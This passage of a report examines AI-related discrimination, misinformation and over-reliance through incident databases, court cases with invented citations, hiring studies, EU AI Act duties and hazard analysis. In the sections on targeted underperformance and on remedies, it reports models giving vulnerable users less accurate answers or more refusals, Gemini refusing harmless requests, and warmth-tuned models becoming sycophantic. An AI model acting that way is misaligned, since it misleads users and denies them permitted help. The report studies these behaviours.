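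Claude Opus 5.5 and a human coder agreed closely on 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.92 across all the labels. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, recoded a tenth of the incidents, and its kappa with Opus 5.5 for the risk type was between 0.88 and 0.90. Different coders can therefore apply the codebook consistently. But the codebook required every coder to pick one main risk per incident, so their agreement doesn't show that each incident had only one. Two models from the same company may also make the same mistakes.

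### What companies had told investors

Allmendinger and colleagues used the labels to test whether companies warn investors about the harms their AI causes. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after the event. They counted a risk as disclosed if a filing named the same subdomain as the incident. In half of the incidents, the company never disclosed the risk.

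The table shows the results for the three harms. The incident counts are estimates calculated from other figures in the paper, and each percentage range covers a group of subdomains with similar results.

| Subdomain | Incidents among the 1,901 | Share never disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 125 to 150 | 55% to 64% |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | About 170 | 30% to 42% |
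| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | At most 110 | 55% to 64% |

Allmendinger and colleagues think companies mainly disclose harms that could cost them money. Disclosures about over-reliance only partly fit this explanation. Tesla has warned investors for years about crashes involving its driver-assistance features, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap have disclosed little about over-reliance on their chatbots. In 35 of the 38 incidents where companies did disclose a risk from people's interaction with AI, they named only themselves as harmed in their filings.

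In the group of five subdomains that includes discrimination and over-reliance, the share of incidents with an undisclosed risk fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% since then. Most companies started disclosing AI risks after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6% of new disclosures came within a year after a similar incident at the same company.

A coder's choice of label can determine whether a company seems to have given a warning. If someone acts on a false answer from Alphabet's chatbot, a coder could label the incident as false information or as over-reliance. Alphabet's filings mention "inaccuracies", so the incident counts as disclosed under the first label but may well count as undisclosed under the second. Allmendinger and colleagues also matched incidents by the Repository's seven broad domains, which reduced the undisclosed share from 50% to 42%. Matching by domain would not solve this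 problem, because the three harms belong to different domains.

### What the counts leave out

Single labels probably hide over-reliance more than the other two harms. The AI Incident Database publishes an automatic classification that assigns each of 988 incidents to a single domain. The five most common domains account for 948 incidents, which leaves at most 40, or 4%, for the other two domains, one of which includes over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for over-reliance directly in a larger set of incidents from the same database and found it in 11%. The difference makes sense because over-reliance usually comes to public attention only when the software has also done something wrong, and the incident can be labeled for that instead.

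Discrimination shows a similar gap. The automatic classification puts 115 of the 988 incidents (12%) under subdomain 1.1, while *AI for All* (2024) found that 189 of 551 incidents (34%) were related to diversity and inclusion. That category is broader, since an incident can concern race or gender without involving unfair treatment. But even the whole domain of discrimination and toxicity, which includes hate speech and other harmful content, accounts for only 22% of the 988 incidents.

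Some researchers let an incident have several labels. *From Incidents to Insights* does this for the groups that incidents harm, and uses the Jaccard index to measure how often two groups appear together. The index divides the number of incidents that have both labels by the number that have at least one. The same method would work for the three harms. If 100 incidents involved false information, 80 involved over-reliance and 60 involved both, the index would be 60 / (100 + 80 − 60), or 0.5. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* instead scores the severity of each incident in ten categories of harm.

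No coding method can recover an incident that nobody reported. The databases rely on press reports and overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. In the sample that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings, companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Some harms are also easier for the press to report than others. A reporter can use one screenshot to show that a chatbot gave a false answer, but discrimination usually becomes visible only when somebody compares many cases. In one record in the data, Stanford researchers tested speech recognition products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found that they got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Without that comparison, a Black customer would have noticed only that the software kept making mistakes. Over-reliance is hard to report because outsiders seldom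 learn whether anyone checked an output before acting on it.

### Invented court citations

Courts are an exception, because opposing lawyers look up the cases a filing cites and judges explain their decisions in writing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge sanctioned them, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

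Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. The database listed 1,398 cases in early May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill.

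These totals imply about five new entries a day both before and after May, so the problem continued at a high level in 2026 without obviously speeding up. They don't measure how often language models invent cases, because an entry also requires a person to file the invented material without checking it and a court to notice. More entries could mean that more people are using AI or that judges have become more alert, even if the models have become more accurate.

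Of the database's 50 latest entries in early May, 28 concerned people who represented themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. The database records financial penalties for nine of those lawyers, from $1,000 to $17,200, and none for the people who represented themselves. Courts mostly gave those people warnings, although some struck out their filings or ignored the arguments that depended on invented cases.

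Invented authorities have also reached judges and arbitrators. In *Payne v. The State*, decided on 5 May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia dealt with two invented cases and two misrepresented ones. The database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as users of AI. The court vacated the trial court's order and sent the case back. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist. Such errors can delay a case for months, even if neither party used AI.

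Specialised legal software hasn't solved the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that use retrieval. Charlotin's recent entries include filings prepared with LexisNexis and CoCounsel, two products made for lawyers. Lawyers have more reason to trust these products than a general chatbot, so they may check their output less, which would offset some of the benefit of a lower error rate.

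In a study of 114 cases involving lawyers, published by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, the great majority of the lawyers came from solo practices or small firms. Lawyers there have fewer colleagues to check a draft, which could explain the result. A fair comparison would also require knowing what share of all court filings comes from small firms.

Discrimination may also be involved. Hicks notes that people often represent themselves because they can't get a lawyer, and those people are less likely to have access to legal databases or know how to verify a citation. The same false output could therefore do more damage to poorer litigants than to companies with large legal teams. Charlotin's database doesn't record income, so it can't show whether this happens.

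### People who follow biased hiring advice

The hiring audits by Karvonen and Marks tested models without recruiters. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested what people do when an AI system gives them biased recommendations. Their 528 participants chose applicants for 16 high- and low-status occupations. The résumés came from equally qualified White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates, whose names and memberships indicated their race. The researchers simulated the recommendations, which let them control how strongly the AI favoured one group.

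Participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates when they had no AI or used an unbiased system. When the system favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Some participants followed the biased advice even though they thought it was poor or unimportant. A hiring manager's scepticism about the software therefore does little to guarantee a fair decision.

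Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task intended to reveal unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. Taking the test increased their selection of candidates who didn't fit a job's usual stereotype by 13%. The test may have made people think about bias just before they chose, so the result doesn't show that it would help a recruiter who had taken it months earlier.

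The participants were not hiring for a real employer. Professional recruiters might resist the advice more because they have to work with the people they choose, or less if they have hundreds of applications to read. The experiment is still direct evidence of how discrimination and over-reliance combine, because the participants showed no racial preference until the software's advice favored one race.

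The usual definition of over-reliance is hard to apply to biased hiring recommendations. When two candidates are equally qualified, recommending either one is not a mistake. A recruiter who checked each recommendation against the résumés would find nothing wrong, because the bias would appear only in the pattern of many decisions. The rule used by Ibrahim and colleagues includes bias if people failed to verify the output, but checking outputs one at a time would not have revealed this bias.

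### Less accurate answers for some users

Some users can also receive more false information than others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked three language models questions about science and common misconceptions. Before each question they added a short description of an invented user, varying the person's education, command of English and country of origin. The questions were the same for every invented user, so any consistent difference in the answers had to come from the descriptions.

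GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 tended, to varying degrees, to answer less accurately for users with less education or weaker English, and for some users from outside the United States. Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when it received no description of the user. A test that counted only false answers would miss these refusals, and so would miss part of the unequal treatment.

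These models are now old, and their successors may behave differently. Real users seldom introduce themselves with a biography, although a chatbot can pick up similar clues from their writing or earlier conversations. The experiment didn't test whether users believed the wrong answers. People with less education or weaker English may find errors harder to spot, which would make the harm more unequal than the error rates. But they may also be more cautious about a chatbot that has misunderstood them before.

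A coder who read a complaint from one of these users would see only a wrong answer and record it as false information instead of unequal performance.

### The Minab school strike

People investigating an incident sometimes disagree about whether AI was involved. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the software company Palantir, had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

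Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, June 2026). The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

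Palantir could be right that its software worked, and the officials could be right that people trusted the result too much, if the system correctly processed old information. Human approval doesn't rule out over-reliance. A rate of 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people may have worked in parallel, so the rate alone doesn't show how long anyone spent checking the school.

To settle the question, investigators would need to know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, how old Maven's information was, and what the person who approved the strike saw. Officers may also have selected the target without AI, in which case the strike would be a military intelligence failure and not an AI incident. A coder who has to assign one risk type from press reports would be choosing between unconfirmed explanations.

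### Errors multiplied by acceptance

A simple model combines the three harms by extending the hospital's drug-warning calculation to two groups. It is only an illustration, and all its figures are invented. Suppose that software gives one output about each person, and that a wrong output harms the person only if a user accepts it. For each group:

people harmed = people in the group × error rate × share of wrong outputs accepted

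Two groups have 1,000 people each. The software gives wrong outputs for 5% of group A and 15% of group B, and users accept 60% of those outputs. The table shows the starting position and three possible changes.

| | Harmed in group A | Harmed in group B | Total | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of 5% and 15%, 60% accepted | 30 | 90 | 120 | 3 |
| Same errors, 30% accepted | 15 | 45 | 60 | 3 |
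| Errors of 10% in both groups, 60% accepted | 60 | 60 | 120 | 1 |
| Errors of 10% in both groups, 30% accepted | 30 | 30 | 60 | 1 |

Halving acceptance prevents half of the harm, but people in group B are still three times as likely to suffer it. The gap between the groups shrinks from 60 people to 30, so an analyst would report an improvement in fairness if they measured the difference but not if they measured the ratio.

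Equalising the error rates at 10% removes the disparity but doesn't reduce the total number of people harmed, and it doubles the number harmed in group A from 30 to 60. Lowering group B's error rate to 5% would be better because only 30 people would be harmed in each group, but the developers would have to make the software more accurate rather than just shift errors between groups.

Users can also accept wrong outputs about one group more often than about another. Suppose the software is wrong about 10% of the people in each group, but users accept 40% of the wrong outputs about group A and 80% of those about group B, perhaps because the errors about group B match a stereotype. The software then harms 40 of every 1,000 people in group A and 80 of every 1,000 in group B. A test of the model alone would show equal error rates and miss this difference in harm.

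The model also assumes that acceptance stays the same when the error rate changes, but users who see fewer mistakes may check less. If the developers halved both error rates and acceptance rose from 60% to 90%, the number of people harmed would fall only from 120 to 90. The formula leaves out the correct outputs that users reject, and it counts a missed clinic visit and a fatal mistake as equal.

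Two kinds of harm don't fit the model. One is an unfair decision based on an accurate prediction, as in the health program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. An analyst who counted only wrong cost predictions as errors would find almost no difference between Black and white patients, so the formula would miss the extra care that sicker Black patients lost.

The other case is an automated decision with no user, such as a rejection that hiring software sends without a recruiter seeing it. Setting acceptance to 100% gives the right number, but nobody has accepted anything. The codebook by Allmendinger and colleagues records such cases separately, as acts that took effect with no person reviewing them or able to stop them. Under its rules, the person harmed never counts as the human in the loop. An applicant who is rejected automatically can't over-rely on the software, because she has no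 choice about whether to follow it. The employer did choose to let the software decide alone, but that counts as over-reliance only if the definition covers organisations as well as individual users.

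## Whether the three harms need different engineering responses

An employer whose hiring software automatically rejects applicants could have a recruiter approve every rejection. The recruiter might catch some mistakes, but the software would still be biased, and participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues often followed biased recommendations. The employer would need to correct the software and change how recruiters use it, and different people would probably do these two jobs.

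### The case for separate responses

The hospital's program needs at least three kinds of repair.

| Harm | Test data | Pass criterion | Place of repair | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Scores and later health of many patients, with their language group | The program misses similar shares of ill patients in each group | Training data, labels or cutoffs | The medical software firm |
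| Misinformation | Drug warnings and a reliable drug reference | Few warnings are false, and few real dangers go unmentioned | The language model, or a database check after it | The model company and the software firm |
| Over-reliance | Doctors' decisions on notes known to be right or wrong | Doctors with the program decide better than either alone | The screen, the doctors' training and their workload | The software firm and the hospital |

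None of these tests can replace another. The tests and repairs also need different kinds of access, since only the hospital can watch its doctors at work and only the model company can retrain the language model.

Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) make a related case in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* for treating human oversight as its own category of software requirement. Engineers have established methods for writing requirements about safety, security, privacy and ethics, but not for specifying who must review an output, what that person needs to know and when they can overrule the software. Without such a requirement, there can be a "responsibility gap", where nobody has both the control and the understanding needed to answer for a result.

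In a user study, experts rated requirements written with the new method higher on six of seven quality measures than requirements written with an existing method. Most participants were students, and nobody has tested the new method on a real industrial project. The method also finds gaps by comparing what the software does with what each person around it does, so even a separate oversight requirement depends on knowing how the software fails.

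### Separate duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns separate duties to providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many hiring tools and some AI in medical devices:

- **Article 10** covers data. Providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to discrimination, and must take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them.
- **Article 14** covers human oversight. Providers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.
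- **Article 15** covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and its instructions must state how accurate it is.

These articles match the three harms only roughly. Article 10 is about data, so it doesn't directly address an unfair cutoff. Article 15 also deals with bias, because it requires providers of systems that keep learning to stop biased outputs from distorting future inputs. A chatbot that answers questions about air fares would probably not be high-risk, so the accuracy duty wouldn't apply to it.

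Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to maintain a risk management system for the product's whole life and to consider how the measures they take under the different articles affect one another. European law therefore supports separate tests within a common process, but gives little support to three independent programmes.

None of these duties applies yet. The law that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists medical devices in the later group, so the hospital's program would belong there if it counted as a high-risk medical device.

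Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same law widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This change matters mainly for discrimination, which developers can't measure without knowing who belongs to which group.

Most of the technical standards that would explain how to meet the duties are unfinished. The European Commission asked for separate standards on subjects including risk management, datasets, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, according to its *General FAQ*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* reports that the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Companies want these standards because the law presumes that a system that follows them meets the corresponding duties.

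In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by letting drafts that passed consultation skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says comments from the consultation would have to wait for the next version. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

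The only harmonised standard so far, EN 18286, covers quality management, which is how a company organises its work. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the standard's official listing on 19 October 2026. According to a 2026 list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, the standards on risk management, human oversight and bias are still in development.

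The bias standard may be especially hard to finish. In a 2025 outline, the working group's convenor, James Davenport, included sections on reducing bias in raw data and in the labels people add to it, but wrote "help welcomed" beside the section on measuring bias (Davenport, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). The medical software firm can already organise its quality management to an official standard, but that standard doesn't specify how large a gap between language groups is acceptable.

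### A hazard analysis of the hospital's program

The argument for a common process is that several faults together can harm a patient, and a team that looks at only one fault may choose the wrong repair. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, analysts try to avoid this by starting from the losses and working back to their causes. They repeat the method's four steps as the design changes.

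The hospital starts by asking patients, doctors and managers what they stand to lose. Two answers might be a patient's health and equal treatment for every language group. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to these losses:

- Patients go home without the follow-up they need.
- Patients go home on the wrong medicines.
- Patients in one language group get less follow-up than equally ill patients in another.

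Negating each hazard gives a constraint, such as "equally ill patients must get equal follow-up". The list of hazards doesn't include "the model hallucinates" or "the doctor trusts the program too much", because these are causes of hazards.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The doctor controls the patient's care by signing notes, ordering visits and stopping medicines. The ward chart and the program's notes give the doctor information, called feedback. Managers control how much time the doctor has, and the software firm controls the program. The diagram would also show any missing feedback. For instance, the firm may never learn which patients came back with complications.

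In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe if someone takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or not long enough. In the last step, they ask why each unsafe action might happen and write requirements to prevent it.

| Unsafe action | Hazard | A possible reason | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
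| The doctor signs a "no follow-up" note for a patient with a new fever | Missing follow-up | The program collected the record before the fever began, and the screen doesn't say so | The program must collect the record again before anyone can sign |
| The doctor doesn't order a visit for an ill patient with a thin record | Unequal follow-up | Nobody compares results between language groups | The hospital must compare them every three months and inform the firm |
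| The doctor stops a medicine that the patient needs | Wrong medicines | The doctor assumes that the program has checked its warnings | The program must block warnings that a drug database doesn't confirm |
| Doctors stop checking notes after a few weeks | All three | Managers allow 30 seconds for each note | Managers must schedule enough time and test whether doctors still catch errors |

The fever case shows the advantage of a single analysis. A team responsible only for over-reliance might have trained the doctor, even though collecting the record again would remove the error before any doctor saw it. A team responsible only for accuracy might have tested the model on complete records and found nothing wrong.

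The analysis also shows that the pass criteria depend on one another. Suppose the hospital decides that false warnings may put no more than 2 patients on the wrong medicines for every 1,000 warnings. If doctors accept 20% of false warnings, up to 1% of warnings can be false:

0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002

If doctors accept 40% of the false warnings about patients who speak a minority language, perhaps because those patients find it harder to object, the limit on false warnings for that group falls to 0.5%. The firm therefore has to measure reliance separately for each group before it can set the limits.

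STPA identifies ways losses could happen but doesn't estimate their probability, so it doesn't provide these percentages. The hospital would still need the separate tests to find out how often each loss happens.

### Trials of hazard analysis on social harms

Engineers developed STPA for systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, so it wasn't obvious that it would work for a harm like discrimination. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies for their views on STPA and on Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an older method that lists the ways each part or step can fail and scores them by severity, likelihood and chance of detection.

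The researchers concluded that both methods could give useful structure to work that was often disjointed and inconsistent, but would be hard to fit into the fast pace of AI companies. The interviews, which mostly lasted about an hour, recorded first impressions, and only two of the 30 participants were engineers. Rismani and colleagues also cite Martelaro and colleagues, who concluded from eight interviews that existing hazard analysis tools can't readily support machine learning systems.

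A later project, *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), applied STPA to three real cases: an algorithm that predicts sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The researchers used these cases to develop guidelines called PHASE. They kept STPA's four steps but had to widen the list of losses to include social harms. They also found that an AI system's place in the control structure can change. A sepsis alert that doctors are free to ignore only informs them, but it effectively controls them if the hospital makes them follow it.

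The sepsis case supports the argument for a common process. The researchers point out that auditing only the alert model for fairness or accuracy could show acceptable performance even if babies were harmed because a doctor trusted or misread an imperfect alert. They inferred this from the design rather than observing it. The hospital was running the algorithm only for research, and its doctors weren't using the alerts.

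A table in PHASE's worked example about COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, links "loss of justice" to a judge who misunderstands a prediction, a dataset that leaves out some racial groups, and a model that predicts inaccurately. These correspond fairly well to over-reliance, discrimination and false output. But a judge's misunderstanding is a cause, not a hazard, under the handbook's rule. If the people who adapted the method find it hard to separate causes from hazards, a busy development team probably will too.

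In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tested how far a language model could reduce the work of hazard analysis. They analysed an everyday application that recommends hiking trails, using GPT-4o to suggest ideas at each step. They identified 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. Identifying hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

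Using the method, the researchers found some problems they say they would otherwise have missed, such as the application recommending trails in hazardous conditions. They also found that one of their own safeguards, a monitoring dashboard, was weak because nothing ensured that anyone would check it regularly or keep responding after many false alarms. They then proposed automatic alerts, a procedure for removing false alarms, and monthly meetings with the person in charge. This is the same problem as with the doctor who stops reading notes, and testing the language model wouldn't have revealed it.

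Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for only three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, the lack of a dashboard, and users' inability to withdraw consent. None of these is primarily about discrimination or false information. They admit that the analysis quickly became unmanageable and could feel like bureaucratic paperwork. They also warn developers not to over-rely on the language model that helps them.

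PHASE recommends no more than ten losses to keep the work manageable. This limit is sensible, but whoever shortens the list decides which harms the analysis covers. A hospital could follow every step correctly and still ignore discrimination if nobody from the affected group helped choose the losses. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare results.

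None of these trials compared products built with hazard analysis to products built without it. They show that people can describe all three harms in one analysis, but not that doing so prevents more harm than a good separate test for each.

### When one remedy makes another harm worse

A stronger reason to coordinate the work is that correcting one harm can cause another. For example, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people in its pictures, which counters the tendency of image generators to draw doctors as white men. But Gemini also did this when users asked for historical scenes, and in February 2024 it produced racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Google then stopped it from generating pictures of people.

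Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan said the tuning had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range of people. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google applied the remedy too broadly, since a model can show a varied set of doctors and still depict a 1943 army unit accurately. A tester who checked only for stereotypes would have missed the error, which a few historical requests would have exposed.

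Making a chatbot warmer can make it less truthful. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to give warmer answers and compared them with the originals. The warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks that included factual questions and medical advice. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the users said they were sad.

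A company might train its chatbot to be warmer after it insulted someone, or to win over people who avoid the software, though warmth doesn't directly remedy any of the three harms. The training could increase both misinformation and over-reliance, because the answers would be less accurate and users might find them harder to doubt. The warm models performed about as well as before on standard tests of ability, so a company that repeated only those tests would have missed the problem.

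Abstention, which reduces false answers by withholding doubtful ones, can increase discrimination. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested abstention on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). Abstaining usually raised average accuracy, but it often widened the accuracy gap between groups and sometimes lowered accuracy for the group that was already worse off.

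This can happen when a model assigns high confidence to its wrong scores for a group. Suppose the hospital's scoring model is wrong about 30 of 100 patients who speak a minority language. The firm sets it to withhold its least confident scores, which removes 40 correct scores and 10 wrong ones. The remaining 50 scores include 20 errors, so the error rate rises from 30% to 40%. The other 50 patients get no score and may have to wait for someone to assess them.

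Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped groups more evenly when developers had first trained the model to be similarly accurate for each of them. The firm should therefore try to close the gap between language groups before it lets the model abstain. The study used models that sort items into categories, so the same order is less certain to work for chatbots. Chatbots can also refuse some groups more than others, as when Claude 3 Opus declined more questions from less educated users.

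Some conflicts are small. Most of the models that Karvonen and Marks edited to remove hiring gaps lost little general knowledge. In a survey by Gao and colleagues, 64% of developers agreed that trade-offs between performance and preventing failures were a challenge, and 14% disagreed. That was the lowest agreement for any challenge with a reported percentage.

The practical response to such conflicts is to repeat all three tests after any significant change, even one meant to fix a single harm. This is harder when separate companies make the changes. If the model company makes its model warmer, the hospital may see more false warnings without knowing that the model has changed.

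### Remedies that reduce several harms

Better data can reduce discrimination and false output together. One developer interviewed by Gao and colleagues was building speech recognition for children in rural areas, where the model often misunderstood local accents. The team worked with local organisations to record more varied speech and trained the model on it. If this succeeded, the model would get fewer words wrong overall and the gap between accents would shrink. Another developer rewrote test questions that assumed American culture, which helps a team find errors that the original questions would miss.

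Links to reliable sources can reduce both misinformation and over-reliance, because the program can check a drug warning against the source before showing it and the doctor can check it afterwards. The benefit may be unequal, though, since a source available only in the majority language is of little use to patients who don't read that language and want to check the advice at home.

A shared record would help with all three harms. For each note, the hospital could keep the program's output, the doctor's decision, the patient's language group and the later outcome. The firm could then use the same data to calculate error rates, how often doctors accept errors, and the differences between language groups. The hospital would have to protect this information because it combines medical records with group membership and shows how individual doctors perform.

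The hospital could also test all three harms together by giving doctors practice notes, some with planted errors, about patients from both language groups. Suppose doctors catch 80% of the errors about majority-language patients and 60% of the errors about minority-language patients. Better training might raise both figures, but the hospital would also need to find out why they differ.

### What developers do now

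Gao and colleagues provide some evidence on whether developers already treat the harms differently. They studied downstream developers, such as those at the medical software firm. They analysed interviews with 16 developers, surveyed 86 practitioners, and classified 874 incidents downloaded from the AI Incident Database in January 2025. Two researchers independently labelled the incidents, which could each have more than one label. Their kappa was 0.71 in the early rounds, which Gao and colleagues consider good agreement.

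| Concern | Interviewees who raised it | Average importance in the survey (out of 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 of 16 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Unreliable output, including hallucination | 8 of 16 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use, including over-reliance | 6 of 16 | 4.21 | 30.9% |

These categories don't match the three harms exactly. The first combines discrimination with violent and sexual content. The second includes a car that runs a red light as well as a chatbot that invents a fact, and the third includes people using software for purposes it wasn't meant for. The study is therefore only an indirect test of how developers handle discrimination, misinformation and over-reliance.

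Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to irresponsible use, because it had the lowest importance score of the eight concerns in the survey but appeared in nearly a third of incidents. The survey scores are weak support for this. Irresponsible use scored only 0.03 points below harmful or biased output, and the highest score was 4.56. More respondents also rated irresponsible use as very or extremely important (81%) than harmful or biased output (78%). The interviews support the conclusion better, because fewer than half of the developers mentioned irresponsible use unprompted.

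In 15.1% of all incidents, the software was unreliable and people also used it irresponsibly. If the two labels were unrelated, they would appear together in about 15.5% of incidents (0.503 × 0.309), so the overlap doesn't show that one leads to the other, although Gao and colleagues see it as a sign that organisations adopt unreliable software too early. Still, about half of the incidents with irresponsible use also involved unreliable software, and in those cases, fixing only the software or only how people used it would have left a known problem in place.

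The survey also asked how often people used particular safeguards, on a scale from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 (a critical priority). Respondents reported iteratively refining their models and systems more often for problems with model behaviour than for misuse (averages of 3.24 and 2.98, p = 0.004). They also reported testing more often for problems with model behaviour (3.22 and 2.94, p = 0.004). Differences this large would be unlikely if respondents treated the two kinds of problem alike.

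Developers therefore seem to adjust their work only slightly to the type of problem. Both differences are less than 0.3 points on a four-point scale, and respondents used the same safeguards fairly often for both types. The comparison can't separate discrimination from misinformation, because "model behaviour" includes both. "Misuse" combines careless users with deliberate attackers, so the lower scores may partly reflect the difficulty of testing for attacks. All the answers are self-reported, and few participants built safety-critical software.

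Some gaps in the developers' work affect all three harms. Few interviewees described studying the risks before choosing a model, and one said that with a well-known supplier such as Meta, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". 79% of survey respondents agreed that unclear policies make it harder to deal with failures. Gao and colleagues recommend a checklist of specific actions for small companies and open-source projects that lack the resources for a full hazard analysis, although they accept that a checklist can't replace one.

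Collecting feedback from users was the least common safeguard in the survey, with an average of 2.86, and 12.8% of respondents said they never did it. Some developers regarded it as outside their job. This gap probably matters most for over-reliance. Developers can look for biased scores and false statements before release, but they have to study users to learn whether people check the software's output.
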